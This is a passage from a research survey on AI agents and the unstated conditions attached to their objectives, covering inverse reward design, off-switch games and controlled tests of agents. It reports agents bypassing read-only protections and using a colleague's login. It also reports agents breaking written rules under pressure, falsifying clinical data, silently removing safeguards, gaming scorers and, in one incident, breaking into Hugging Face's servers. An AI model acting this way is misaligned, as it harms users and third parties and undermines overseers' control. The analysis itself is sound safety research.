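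The theorem assumes that the agent cannot affect when the person reveals the true objective. Turner and colleagues warn that, in practice, an agent may keep its options open by preventing people from correcting it. AUP's penalty on gains in ability is meant to discourage this, but Turner and colleagues have not derived AUP from the game. They describe choosing the baseline and which changes to penalise as "more of an art than a science".

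## Learning the unstated conditions from people

In the delayed specification game, the agent waits for a person to reveal the true objective. People also give evidence of what they left unsaid without meaning to, through the objectives they write, the state of the rooms they live in and their reactions to a machine's plans. Several methods use this evidence to estimate what the person wants, then optimise the estimate instead of the literal request.

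### Lava that the designer never considered

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which her objective does not penalise. If it follows the objective literally, it may drive straight in.

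Inverse reward design treats Alice's objective as evidence about what she wants, and assumes that she chose it because it leads to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. If $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights she wrote, $w^*$ the true set and $\tilde{M}$ the environment she was thinking of, then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde{\phi}\right)$$

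Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average amount of each feature, such as grass or dirt, that the robot encounters when it follows $\tilde{w}$ in $\tilde{M}$, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing objectives. Since $\tilde{M}$ has no lava, the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whatever she writes, and the true weight of lava drops out of the formula. She would have been equally likely to write this objective whether she hated lava or loved it. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her objective, whereas a literal robot would conclude that lava doesn't matter.

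Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each square of dirt subtracts 1. The direct route crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, and the detour crosses ten squares of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible values for a square of lava.

| True value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −184 | 10 |
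| 0 | 16 | 10 |
| +100 | 216 | 10 |
| Average | 16 | 10 |

A robot that maximises the average still drives through the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the route with the best worst case, here the detour. In small simulated worlds where lava covered 5% of the map, their robot entered lava much less often than the literal robot. The method helped even when the robot had no lava detector and received each square only as a list of 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier had already labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. For inverse reward design, the inference was harder because it involved finding a weighted sum of features that matched behaviour planned on the labelled map, and also estimating how uncertain the weights were.

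Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. This kind of planning needs a neutral reference point. If the designer shifts the scale so that one action scores zero under every candidate objective, the robot chooses that action unless another is better under all of them. The designer has to choose this reference, much like the baseline for an impact penalty. The average behaviour from the training environment worked best as the reference in the tests.

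The method requires the robot to be given the situations the designer had in mind. An engineer with a set of test maps can reasonably provide them, but a person who types one line to an assistant has no such set. The method also assumes that the candidate objectives include the true one, or something close to it, and that the designer's mistakes aren't systematic.

### What an unbroken vase implies

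A room that people have been using reflects what they want. Amodei and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect disturbances to be bad on average. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) builds on this idea and presents a method for inferring what people want from the state of their surroundings. For example, if a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a room that Alice keeps crossing, she has probably been walking round it.

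Suppose someone indifferent to the vase would knock it over on one crossing in five, and someone who cares about it on one in a hundred. If a robot starts out thinking Alice is equally likely to be either, then after seeing her cross safely once, it should be 55% confident that she cares about the vase. After twenty safe crossings, it should be almost 99% confident.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm does this for whole histories. It adds up the probabilities of all the action sequences that could have led to the present state $s_0$, assuming that Alice usually but not always acts in her own interest. It then searches for the preferences $\theta$ that maximise $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$. The robot maximises a weighted sum of these preferences and its stated objective.

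Unlike an impact penalty, the method can tell wanted side effects from unwanted ones. In one test, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a fresh battery, and the robot's only instruction is to go to a purple door. Relative reachability treats using up a battery as damage, so it lets the train stop. The new method finds one of the two batteries gone and the train still running, infers that Alice wants it to run, and delivers the other battery. (It also infers that she dislikes having batteries around, because the evidence fits that equally well.)

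The same reasoning fails for a vase that Alice never went near. Its survival is no evidence that she cares about it, so the method gives the vase a weight of almost zero and the robot breaks it on the way to the door. An agent with a simple impact penalty spares it. The robot also spares the vase if it is unsure where Alice started, because some of her possible routes would have passed the vase. A robot that planned for the worst case, as in the lava example, would have a reason to avoid the vase even without evidence that Alice cares about it.

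Shah and colleagues had to tell the robot how its world works and which features might matter. They also point out that the algorithm would miss preferences that are satisfied without any effort on our part. For example, it would not infer that we want oxygen, because the atmosphere contains it regardless of what people do. This hardly matters for a household robot, but for a system that controls a large part of the economy, goods that nobody had to arrange may be among the most important omitted variables.

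Deep RLSP, the algorithm in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), relaxes some of these requirements by learning to simulate backwards from the observed state. The paper still says that information from the state can't completely replace other supervision.

### Reasons to ask and to wait

A robot can also ask people what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Both know how likely each possible reward function is initially. Researchers now call such games *assistance games*. The robot does well only if it serves the human's preferences, so it has a reason to learn them.

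Uncertainty about what people want can also give a robot a reason to leave its off-switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides. Suppose the robot estimates that its action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 points to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human will stop the action if and only if it is harmful, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

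"The Off-Switch Game" proves that letting a rational human decide whether to switch a robot off never lowers the robot's expected score, and raises it whenever the robot thinks its planned action could be either good or bad. The broom in Soares's Sorcerer's Apprentice example resists being switched off because it treats its objective as certain, so it has nothing to learn from Mickey's attempt to stop it.

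The robot's reason to wait weakens as it becomes more confident. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $9 - 14e$, which is better than acting if $e$ is below about 36%. But if the robot is 99.9% sure that its action is good, waiting is better only if the human errs less than about once in 200 decisions. Sometimes the robot should not wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch. But a robot can be as confident in a mistaken belief as in a correct one.

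*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI system can have an incentive to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational, if the human and the system each see only part of the situation.

These games also need a starting list of what people might want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the usual assumption that both players know the initial probabilities. If the robot assigns zero probability to Alice caring about the vase, it expects to gain nothing by asking her.

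Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only for toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled them up to the game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a structure without knowing the person's plan. The paper argues that ordinary RLHF discourages assistants from asking questions, because it rewards each reply separately, based on how highly people rate it.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to assistants that communicate in ordinary language. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

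Suppose an assistant sees two readings of a request, one with a probability of 70% and the other 30%. Acting on the right one is worth 1, and asking first reduces that value by 0.1. Asking is then worth 0.9, while acting at once on the likelier reading is worth 0.7. If the user can correct a wrong action afterwards, with the same loss of 0.1, acting at once is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the assistant shouldn't ask. But if the wrong action also breaks something worth 5, acting at once is worth 0.97 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.53. The assistant should therefore rely on correction instead of asking only if a mistake can be undone with little loss.

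On a household planning test with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions. REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as that model, and it also did better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models were worse than REVOIR at judging when a question would help, and they generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

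### What language models already know

In the vase and lava experiments, the designers supplied the list of things that might matter. Language models have largely removed the need for this in everyday tasks. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including complaints about broken vases, and then from human feedback on their answers. If a user asks what could go wrong when a robot carries boxes past a vase, a current model will usually name the vase, and probably the wet floor too. REVOIR relies on this ability to propose possible intentions.

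Developers now also state in writing that their models should respect such conditions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells the model to attend to "background desiderata", implicit standards a user might not think to mention. For example, a programmer who asks for a bug fix presumably doesn't want the code rewritten in another language. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells agents to limit the side effects of their work and to inform the user about them.

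The Outcome Pump couldn't process English, so instructions like these would have had no effect on it. With a model, they work only as well as it has been trained to follow them, and in controlled tests a written rule stops some models but not others.

### Barnett, Yudkowsky and the knowing genie

Matthew Barnett argued in October 2023, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that language models should change people's minds about how hard alignment is. His evidence was GPT-4, which could follow the intention behind a request and give sensible answers to moral questions. He did not claim that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had expected AI to be incapable of understanding human values. He distinguished that from two other problems:

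- *Specifying* values means having a function that people can actually consult, and that says how good an outcome is. A system that privately understands our values might lie or stay silent, so its understanding isn't enough.
- Making a system *care* means getting it to act on that function.

Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to solving the specification problem at the level of an ordinary person's judgement, and that MIRI had presented specification, too, as a hard problem. He cited Soares's talk about the broom, in which the first difficulty is that Mickey's objective leaves out other things Mickey cares about. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

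In a May 2024 note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay is about how complex human values are. He thinks this matters because the difficulty is in getting a superintelligence to *want* something that complex, not just predict it.

Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, had made the distinction in his September 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. In passages that Barnett quotes, Bensinger considers an AI system that starts with an objective its programmers wrote and later becomes clever enough to understand human values completely, but still acts on the original objective. The programmers can't solve this by telling it to adopt better values once it understands them, because they have to write that instruction in code too, with the same imperfect understanding. MIRI's technical agenda makes a similar point about evolution. People know that natural selection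 "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

Barnett reads Bensinger's essay as a warning about specification. On this reading, the genie perfectly obeys the objective it was given but doesn't care what its programmers intended, so a better objective would help. This is a fair reading of the quoted passages, and it fits Soares's broom example.

The two sides disagree more about the value of a function you can consult than about requests. Yudkowsky's essay allows for a genie to which one can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", because it shares all of the user's criteria. A short wish is safe if the genie already contains the complexity of those criteria. A language model contains much of that complexity, and a programmer can use a few lines of code to ask it whether a plan is acceptable. Barnett is right that this is a real advance on writing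 out the conditions by hand. Barnett also quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's, who concedes that the two colleagues hadn't expected such ability with language so early.

But a model that judges plans about as well as an ordinary person may not be good enough when a strong optimiser searches for plans that pass. Suppose the model wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If an assistant thinks of a single harmful plan, the model will almost certainly reject it. An optimiser that tries a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that pass, and if those score highest, it will choose one of them. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of over-optimisation in learned reward models. A capable system might also deceive or tamper with the model that judges it.

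Optimists answer that checking a plan is usually easier than producing one, and that people can use several tools and models to help. That is plausible when the checker can see the plan's effects. So Barnett's argument is strong for assistants that consider a few ordinary plans, but it weakens as search gets stronger. He said explicitly that he had not shown how to make a system care, so that problem would remain even with a perfect judge.

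### Do trained networks pursue their reward?

The argument about caring assumes that an AI system has an objective in the way that the broom does. Alexander Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, challenged a common version of this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Many people had reasoned that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward, since reward is what the training maximises. Turner argued that reward's actual role is to change the network. A simple form of the update to the network's parameters $\theta$ is

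$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A high reward makes the action more likely next time. Nothing in this formula gives the network a wish for a large $R$. In Turner's example, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever made it recognise, approach and put away rubbish, and the result may be a robot that is disposed to tidy up.

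If Turner is right, we can't infer a trained system's goals from its reward function. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes might still walk round vases because of habits it learned from human text. It might also have acquired another goal that nobody rewarded.

Critics objected that his claim doesn't cover systems that plan. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, searches ahead for moves that it predicts will lead to a win. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* likewise predicts rewards and searches for actions that earn them. These systems are much closer to outcome optimisers than a network that responds to its situation without planning. A network might also learn to plan this way internally.

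In a later essay, Turner, who also writes as TurnTrout, answered readers who thought that cheating by language models had refuted him. He distinguishes *reward optimisation* from *specification gaming*. In reward optimisation, a system seeks the reward signal for its own sake. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to earn a high score, such as writing a test's expected answers into the program being tested. He says the observed cheating is almost entirely specification gaming. When Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step into tampering with its own reward, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

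He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a system would form its goals before it learned what reward was, but a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. It has also read that clever AIs pursue reward, and might come to imitate them. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one.

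This distinction matters less for side effects than it might seem. An agent whose goal is to pass the tests, rather than to get reward, can still delete somebody's files to pass them. Training can also favour destructive behaviour in an agent that pursues no outcome at all, because training selects for high scores. Suppose an agent completes a task 60% of the time by ordinary means, and 70% of the time if it first deletes another user's files to free memory. At first it deletes the files in 1% of tasks. If each round of training multiplies the odds that it deletes them by $e^{0.1}$, to match the 0.1 advantage in success rate, it will delete them half the time after 46 rounds.

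Suppose graders catch the deletion one time in ten and give those attempts a score of zero. The shortcut then succeeds 63% of the time, still more than 60%, and takes about 153 rounds to reach half. Graders have to catch more than one deletion in seven to discourage the shortcut.

Longer tasks probably make this worse. A grader can check a single answer for any kind of fault, but after a thousand actions may check only whether the final program works, so damage along the way is more likely to go unpunished. Long tasks also reward planning, which makes a system more like an outcome optimiser. However, developers can penalise damage during training if they record what changed, and an agent that destroys its own tools will often fail a long task. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether long training weakens the restraint that models learn from human text.

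### Telling the failures apart

When an agent damages something its user would have wanted spared, it may have lacked the information that the user would mind, had that information but failed to consider it during the task, or taken the damage into account and gone ahead. These explanations call for different remedies, and experiments can partly distinguish them.

To test whether a model knows what the user might object to, an experimenter can describe the agent's plan to the same model in a separate conversation and ask. If the model can't name the damage, it lacks the relevant knowledge, and supplying the missing fact should fix the behaviour.

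If the model names the damage, the experimenter can rerun the task and ask the agent to list everything its plan will affect before it acts, without adding any rule about what to avoid. An agent that had overlooked the damage should now cause much less of it. Oversights should also be more common in long and cluttered tasks, and should not depend much on how useful the shortcut is. The request for a list may hint that the user cares about side effects, so the experimenter needs a comparison in which the agent lists something irrelevant.

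Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked fewer questions when they used more reasoning effort. This does not fit easily with the idea that agents simply fail to notice things, because more reasoning should give a model more opportunity to notice that a request is unclear. The models may have noticed the ambiguity and reasoned their way to a confident guess, which would be a fault of judgement rather than of attention or motivation.

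An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence of its motivation than it appears. TurnTrout points out that a model which writes about getting a higher reward may value reward for its own sake, want it as a means to something else, be repeating what it has read about AI, or mean "doing well". A better test is to vary how much the agent gains by causing damage. If it has just listed the vase among the things its plan will break, and still breaks it to save a hundredth of a second, it gives the vase almost no weight. If it walks round the vase when the detour takes one second but breaks it when the detour takes ten, it gives the vase some weight, and the experimenter can ask the owner whether saving ten seconds justifies breaking it.

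## Controlled tests of AI agents

Recent experiments on AI agents seldom vary how much an agent gains by causing damage. Most give an agent a task it can finish only, or more easily, by overriding something, and record how often it does so.

Controlled tests of AI agents often mix two failures. An agent may ignore a condition that nobody stated, such as leaving a colleague's account alone, or it may break a stated rule. The argument about outcome optimisers directly predicts only the first. A rule in the user's request is part of the stated objective, so an outcome optimiser would take it into account. An agent that breaks such a rule probably has some other fault, such as forgetting it or giving it too little weight.

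A rule in a staff handbook is harder to classify. The agent can read it, but an agent that optimises only the user's request will treat it as a fact about the office rather than a limit on what it may do.

### Conditions nobody stated

The closest match to Mickey's broom is an experiment with rather old models. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, had language models rewrite tweets over several rounds to increase engagement, a goal that doesn't mention politeness. If the rounds made no difference, toxicity would rise in about half of the sequences. With GPT-4 it rose in 76% of them, and with GPT-3.5 in 55%. (Another model, not real readers, scored the engagement.)

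GPT-4 did better when the prompt told it to first write its own list of three to five safety constraints and then obey them. Toxicity rose in only 42% of these sequences, so GPT-4 could list the missing constraint but didn't apply it unprompted. Because the prompt told it both to list constraints and to obey them, the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 had otherwise overlooked the constraint or given it no weight.

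Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested nine later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents that choose by name without reading them often delete every file. In another, the user wants to share an agenda with colleagues, but the file also contains private notes. On average, the agents set out to do the undesirable action in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%.

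These rates don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour. A third of the tasks also have little to do with unstated conditions, because they are contradictory or impossible. An agent that scrolls endlessly through YouTube for a video uploaded 46 years ago wastes effort but doesn't sacrifice anything its user values.

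Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested for *overeagerness*, which is when an agent goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect while trying to achieve that user's goal. They started from real work instead, taking 100 recorded sessions between programmers and a coding agent, cutting each one off partway through, and having a different model take over as the agent. Another model played the user and made up the results of the agent's commands, for at most three more exchanges. Running each session in three situations with three models (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro) produced 900 audits.

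In one situation, the user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow. Terra changed files anyway in 6 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek in 15 and Kimi in 31. In another, the agent's own login failed when it tried to submit work, and a colleague's valid login was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. These login figures may be too low, since in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login. In one session, DeepSeek wrote that switching accounts "might be risky" and then switched. When the simulated user objected, DeepSeek used the colleague's account again to withdraw the submission.

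Read-only files led to far more violations. The agent had to change a particular file that was read-only. The agent got around this restriction in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100, usually by changing the file's permissions. In one run, Kimi tried six different ways around the restriction.

Most of this overreach was minor. On a scale from 1 (least concerning) to 10, each model averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 across the three situations, and below 1.8 even in the audits with read-only files. A programmer may well have made a file read-only by accident, or be happy for an assistant to unlock it.

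### Rules somebody wrote down

To find out whether the agents had mistaken the protection for a fault, Lim and Neo repeated the read-only test with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek then completely stopped bypassing the protection, but Kimi still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of them, it called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and concluded that it had to work around it.

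An outcome optimiser would ignore the protection until somebody mentioned it, as Terra and DeepSeek did, if the rule then became part of its objective. A helpful assistant that had misjudged what the user wanted would do the same, so the test results don't distinguish between them. They do show that a short written rule can be enough for some models, if somebody thinks to write it. Kimi's remaining violations need another explanation, because it had the rule.

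Where a rule appears also matters a great deal. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models whose weights anyone can download 97 tasks set in seven invented organisations. The agent could complete each task only by breaking a rule. One task, for example, was to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. The rule was either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task pointed to. In some runs, the agent was also told not to stop until the work was done and received up to six automatic reminders.

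| Where the rule was | Violations without the push | Violations with the push |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. When pushed to finish, they had opened the relevant text before 98.3% of their violations of document rules. In 87 of 98 violations that a judge model examined, the agent had written the rule down before acting. In the grant task, Gemma 4 12B stopped twice, then paid after the second reminder by using an exception meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user stated the same rule, the same model did not pay, even after all six reminders.

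This is good evidence that some agents give full weight to the request and much less to everything around it, as the argument assumes. But it isn't true of agents in general. Without the push, six of the models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of tasks, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. All twelve followed the user more reliably than the document, but in the group that broke fewer rules the difference was at most 5.2 percentage points.

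The design also makes compliance unusually unrewarding, because the agent can't ask anyone for approval and can obey only by leaving the work unfinished. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models and used only one software framework for running the agents.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 scenarios for *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. In each, the agent's instructions included ethical, legal or safety constraints, and its task came with a performance target that gave it an incentive to break them. In one scenario, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite at least 50 eligible patients, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax M2.7 treated the laboratory results of 25 others as probable data entry errors and overwrote them with qualifying values.

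Violation rates across 12 models ranged from zero in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine models had rates of 25% or above. One version of each scenario ordered the agent to reach the target, while a milder version only mentioned that the target was important. Grok 4.20 still broke constraints in 56.4% of the milder versions.

When Li and colleagues later showed the models their own runs, the models judged between 61% and 96% of their violations unethical, so ignorance explains little of this behaviour. The models may not have considered whether their actions were ethical while working. In two scenarios with nearly identical work, models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. An agent that optimised only for the target would have had the same reason to cheat in both. The difference suggests that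 the setting affects which norms a model applies.

### Rules that disappear along the way

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software often replaces the history with a summary. If the summary omits a rule the user stated, the model has to work as if the rule had never been stated. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to the user's instructions during this summarisation.

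Researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before the software summarised the history. The user then told it to continue, without approving any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction to wait appeared in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions, compared with 28 of the 75 in which the summary omitted the instruction.

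Repeating the instruction straight after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. Deletions may have continued partly because a summary can also change the task. In one session, "suggest deletions" had become "delete promotional and spam emails".

In a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into long conversations, and summaries of those conversations kept 17% of the constraints on average. For constraints taken from programmers' own reports of software problems, the best method kept 28.6%. The models that write these summaries prioritise objectives, progress and next steps. A summary can therefore keep the goal and lose the conditions on it, which leaves the agent with the kind of incomplete objective the argument is about.

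An agent can fail this way without being indifferent to the constraints, and the remedy is fairly simple. Wang and colleagues had a small separate model read only the user's messages, keep a list of constraints, and attach the list to the summary. The list retained more than 90% of the constraints. Most of their results come from conversations they stitched together with the constraint at the start, where summaries were most likely to lose it, so losses in ordinary use could be smaller.

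### Does the damage rise with capability?

The argument implies that stronger search causes more damage. BLIND-ACT supports the simpler claim that more capable agents do more damage because they finish what they start. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, set out to do the undesirable thing in 84.4% of tasks and completed it in 21.1%. GPT-4.1 set out to do it equally often but completed it in 54.1%. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that small models look safer only because they fail to carry out the same intentions. A test that counts only completed damage misses these failed attempts. Incompetence probably also made gpt-oss-20b look safer in Unfinished-Bench, where it often used none of the work tools and so had little opportunity to break a rule.

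Comparisons between related models give mixed results. The first row of the table shows how often toxicity rose, and the other rows show how often each model misbehaved.

| Test | Older or smaller model | Newer or larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, tweets | GPT-3.5: 55% | GPT-4: 76% |
| Wan and colleagues, tasks with tools | GPT-3.5: 31.7% | GPT-4: 22.2% |
| Li and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b: 28.8% | gpt-oss-120b: 36.2% |
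| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B: 43.8% | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview: 28.8% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.1: 6.3% | GPT-5.5: 21.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Grok 4.1: 40.0% | Grok 4.20: 62.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Pro: 55.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 43.8% |

Li and colleagues compared nine pairs of older and newer models. The newer model had a higher violation rate in four pairs and a lower one in five, but only the increases for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than chance variation.

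The larger of the two gpt-oss models misbehaved more often than the smaller one. It tended to read the source code of its tools and exploit settings it found there, while the smaller model ran the tools as they were and accepted the results. In 10 of 80 matched runs only the larger model misbehaved, and in 4 only the smaller one did. This fits the argument that stronger search finds more harmful options. The pattern was reversed with the two Qwen models, where only the smaller one misbehaved in 13 of 80 runs and only the larger one in 1.

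Larger models were not reliably better behaved in Unfinished-Bench either. Qwen 3.8 27B was among the well-behaved models, while gpt-oss-120b, which is more than four times as large, broke document rules in 64.9% of tasks even without the push to finish.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested restraint more directly by giving 17 models 263 pairs of almost identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but decline or query the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Some agents cancelled a flight before checking whether they could book the replacement.

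Liu and colleagues found that knowing when to stop was largely independent of skill at solving tasks. If that is right, capability alone neither causes nor cures the problem. Restraint also doesn't seem to be a single trait, since the best model in Liu and colleagues' test broke constraints in 43.8% of Li and colleagues' runs.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of search strength, because developers change a model's safety training along with its size or version. Unfinished-Bench comes closer because it pushes the same model to finish, which makes it try for longer. With the push, the median run rose from 22 tool calls to 41, and the violation rate for document rules rose by 11.4 percentage points. But in half of the tasks where a model broke a rule only when pushed, it did so before receiving any reminder. Much of the effect may therefore come from the opening instruction, which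 an agent could reasonably take to mean that the user cares a lot about finishing.

The prediction holds best when an agent's abilities grow but its dispositions stay the same. In practice, both change between models, and models from different developers often differ more than small and large models do.

### Ambiguity, judge models and noticing the test

Ambiguous requests could explain most of the read-only results. The written rule eliminated all the violations by Terra and DeepSeek and about 85% of Kimi's. One Terra run is harder to explain this way. When changing the file's permissions failed, Terra found a second protection, a setting that marks a file as unchangeable. It removed that too and never told the user. Lim and Neo say Terra recognised the protection as deliberate, but the words they quote show only that Terra knew what was blocking it.

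Ambiguity about the rule itself explains much less of the rule-breaking in Unfinished-Bench, where agents wrote the rule down before breaking it, or in Li and colleagues' scenarios, where the agents' instructions included the rule. Those agents may still have been unsure whether the rule or the goal should come first.

Errors by judge models affect some results more than others. Lee and colleagues' violation rates don't depend on a judge, because a program checked the logs and the final state of the system. In Lim and Neo's study, a human reviewer agreed with the judge on all eight sampled read-only cases that the reviewer could decide. Agreement was lower for sessions where the user only asked questions, because the judge counted edits to comments and notes. The reviewer would have accepted only about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts, which would reduce Kimi's 31 cases to about 17.

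For BLIND-ACT, three of the researchers checked 48 runs by GPT-4.1. The judge had flagged every case of bad intent, but about one in eleven of its flags was wrong. If that error rate applied to all nine models, the average of 80.8% would fall to about 73%. Li and colleagues did not have people check the verdicts. They used four judge models and excluded each model's verdicts on its own runs. At least three of the judges agreed in 96.5% of runs, though models can share mistakes.

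Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, found that models are much better at recognising that a run went wrong than at finding where. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at separating risky runs from safe ones, but 36 when it had to find the faulty step and name the exact type of fault. Overall violation rates are therefore more reliable than a judge's account of how or why an agent broke a rule.

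An agent that notices a test may behave better than usual, which would make the measured rates too low. Lim and Neo used real sessions partly for this reason. When a judge compared their audits with unrelated real sessions, it mistook the audit for the real one 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the original recordings and 29% for scenarios invented from scratch. The agent made a remark that might have meant it suspected a test in 5 of the 900 audits, but it never said so outright. However, an agent could have had suspicions without writing them down, and it could have noticed that another model had written the first part of the session.

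Detecting a test can also make an agent behave worse. In one run, Kimi raised the possibility that the lock on a file was a "test/sandbox mechanism". An agent that correctly identifies an office as simulated has less reason to respect a lock, because nothing real is at stake. Its behaviour in the simulation could therefore overstate the damage it would do elsewhere.

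## Damage by AI agents in real systems

AI agents have also done damage outside simulated offices. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic soon disclosed smaller incidents of its own. The causes are harder to establish because these incidents were not controlled experiments. The best evidence is what people told the agents, what the agents wrote as they worked, and whether the damage helped them make progress on their task.

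### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit security flaws. Each agent had to use one particular flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Under the instructions, any other approach would count as a failure. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without access to the open internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that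 OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in was a means to an end, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A few days earlier, agents had also used one of OpenAI's internal services so heavily that, as a by-product, it stopped working.

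The rule about which flaw to use was explicit. Leaving other companies' servers alone is the kind of condition people usually take for granted, and the agents generally understood it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. This was the main motive for about 60, while another 30 or so were mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. An AI system made these classifications,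 and the investigators had no time to check them in detail.

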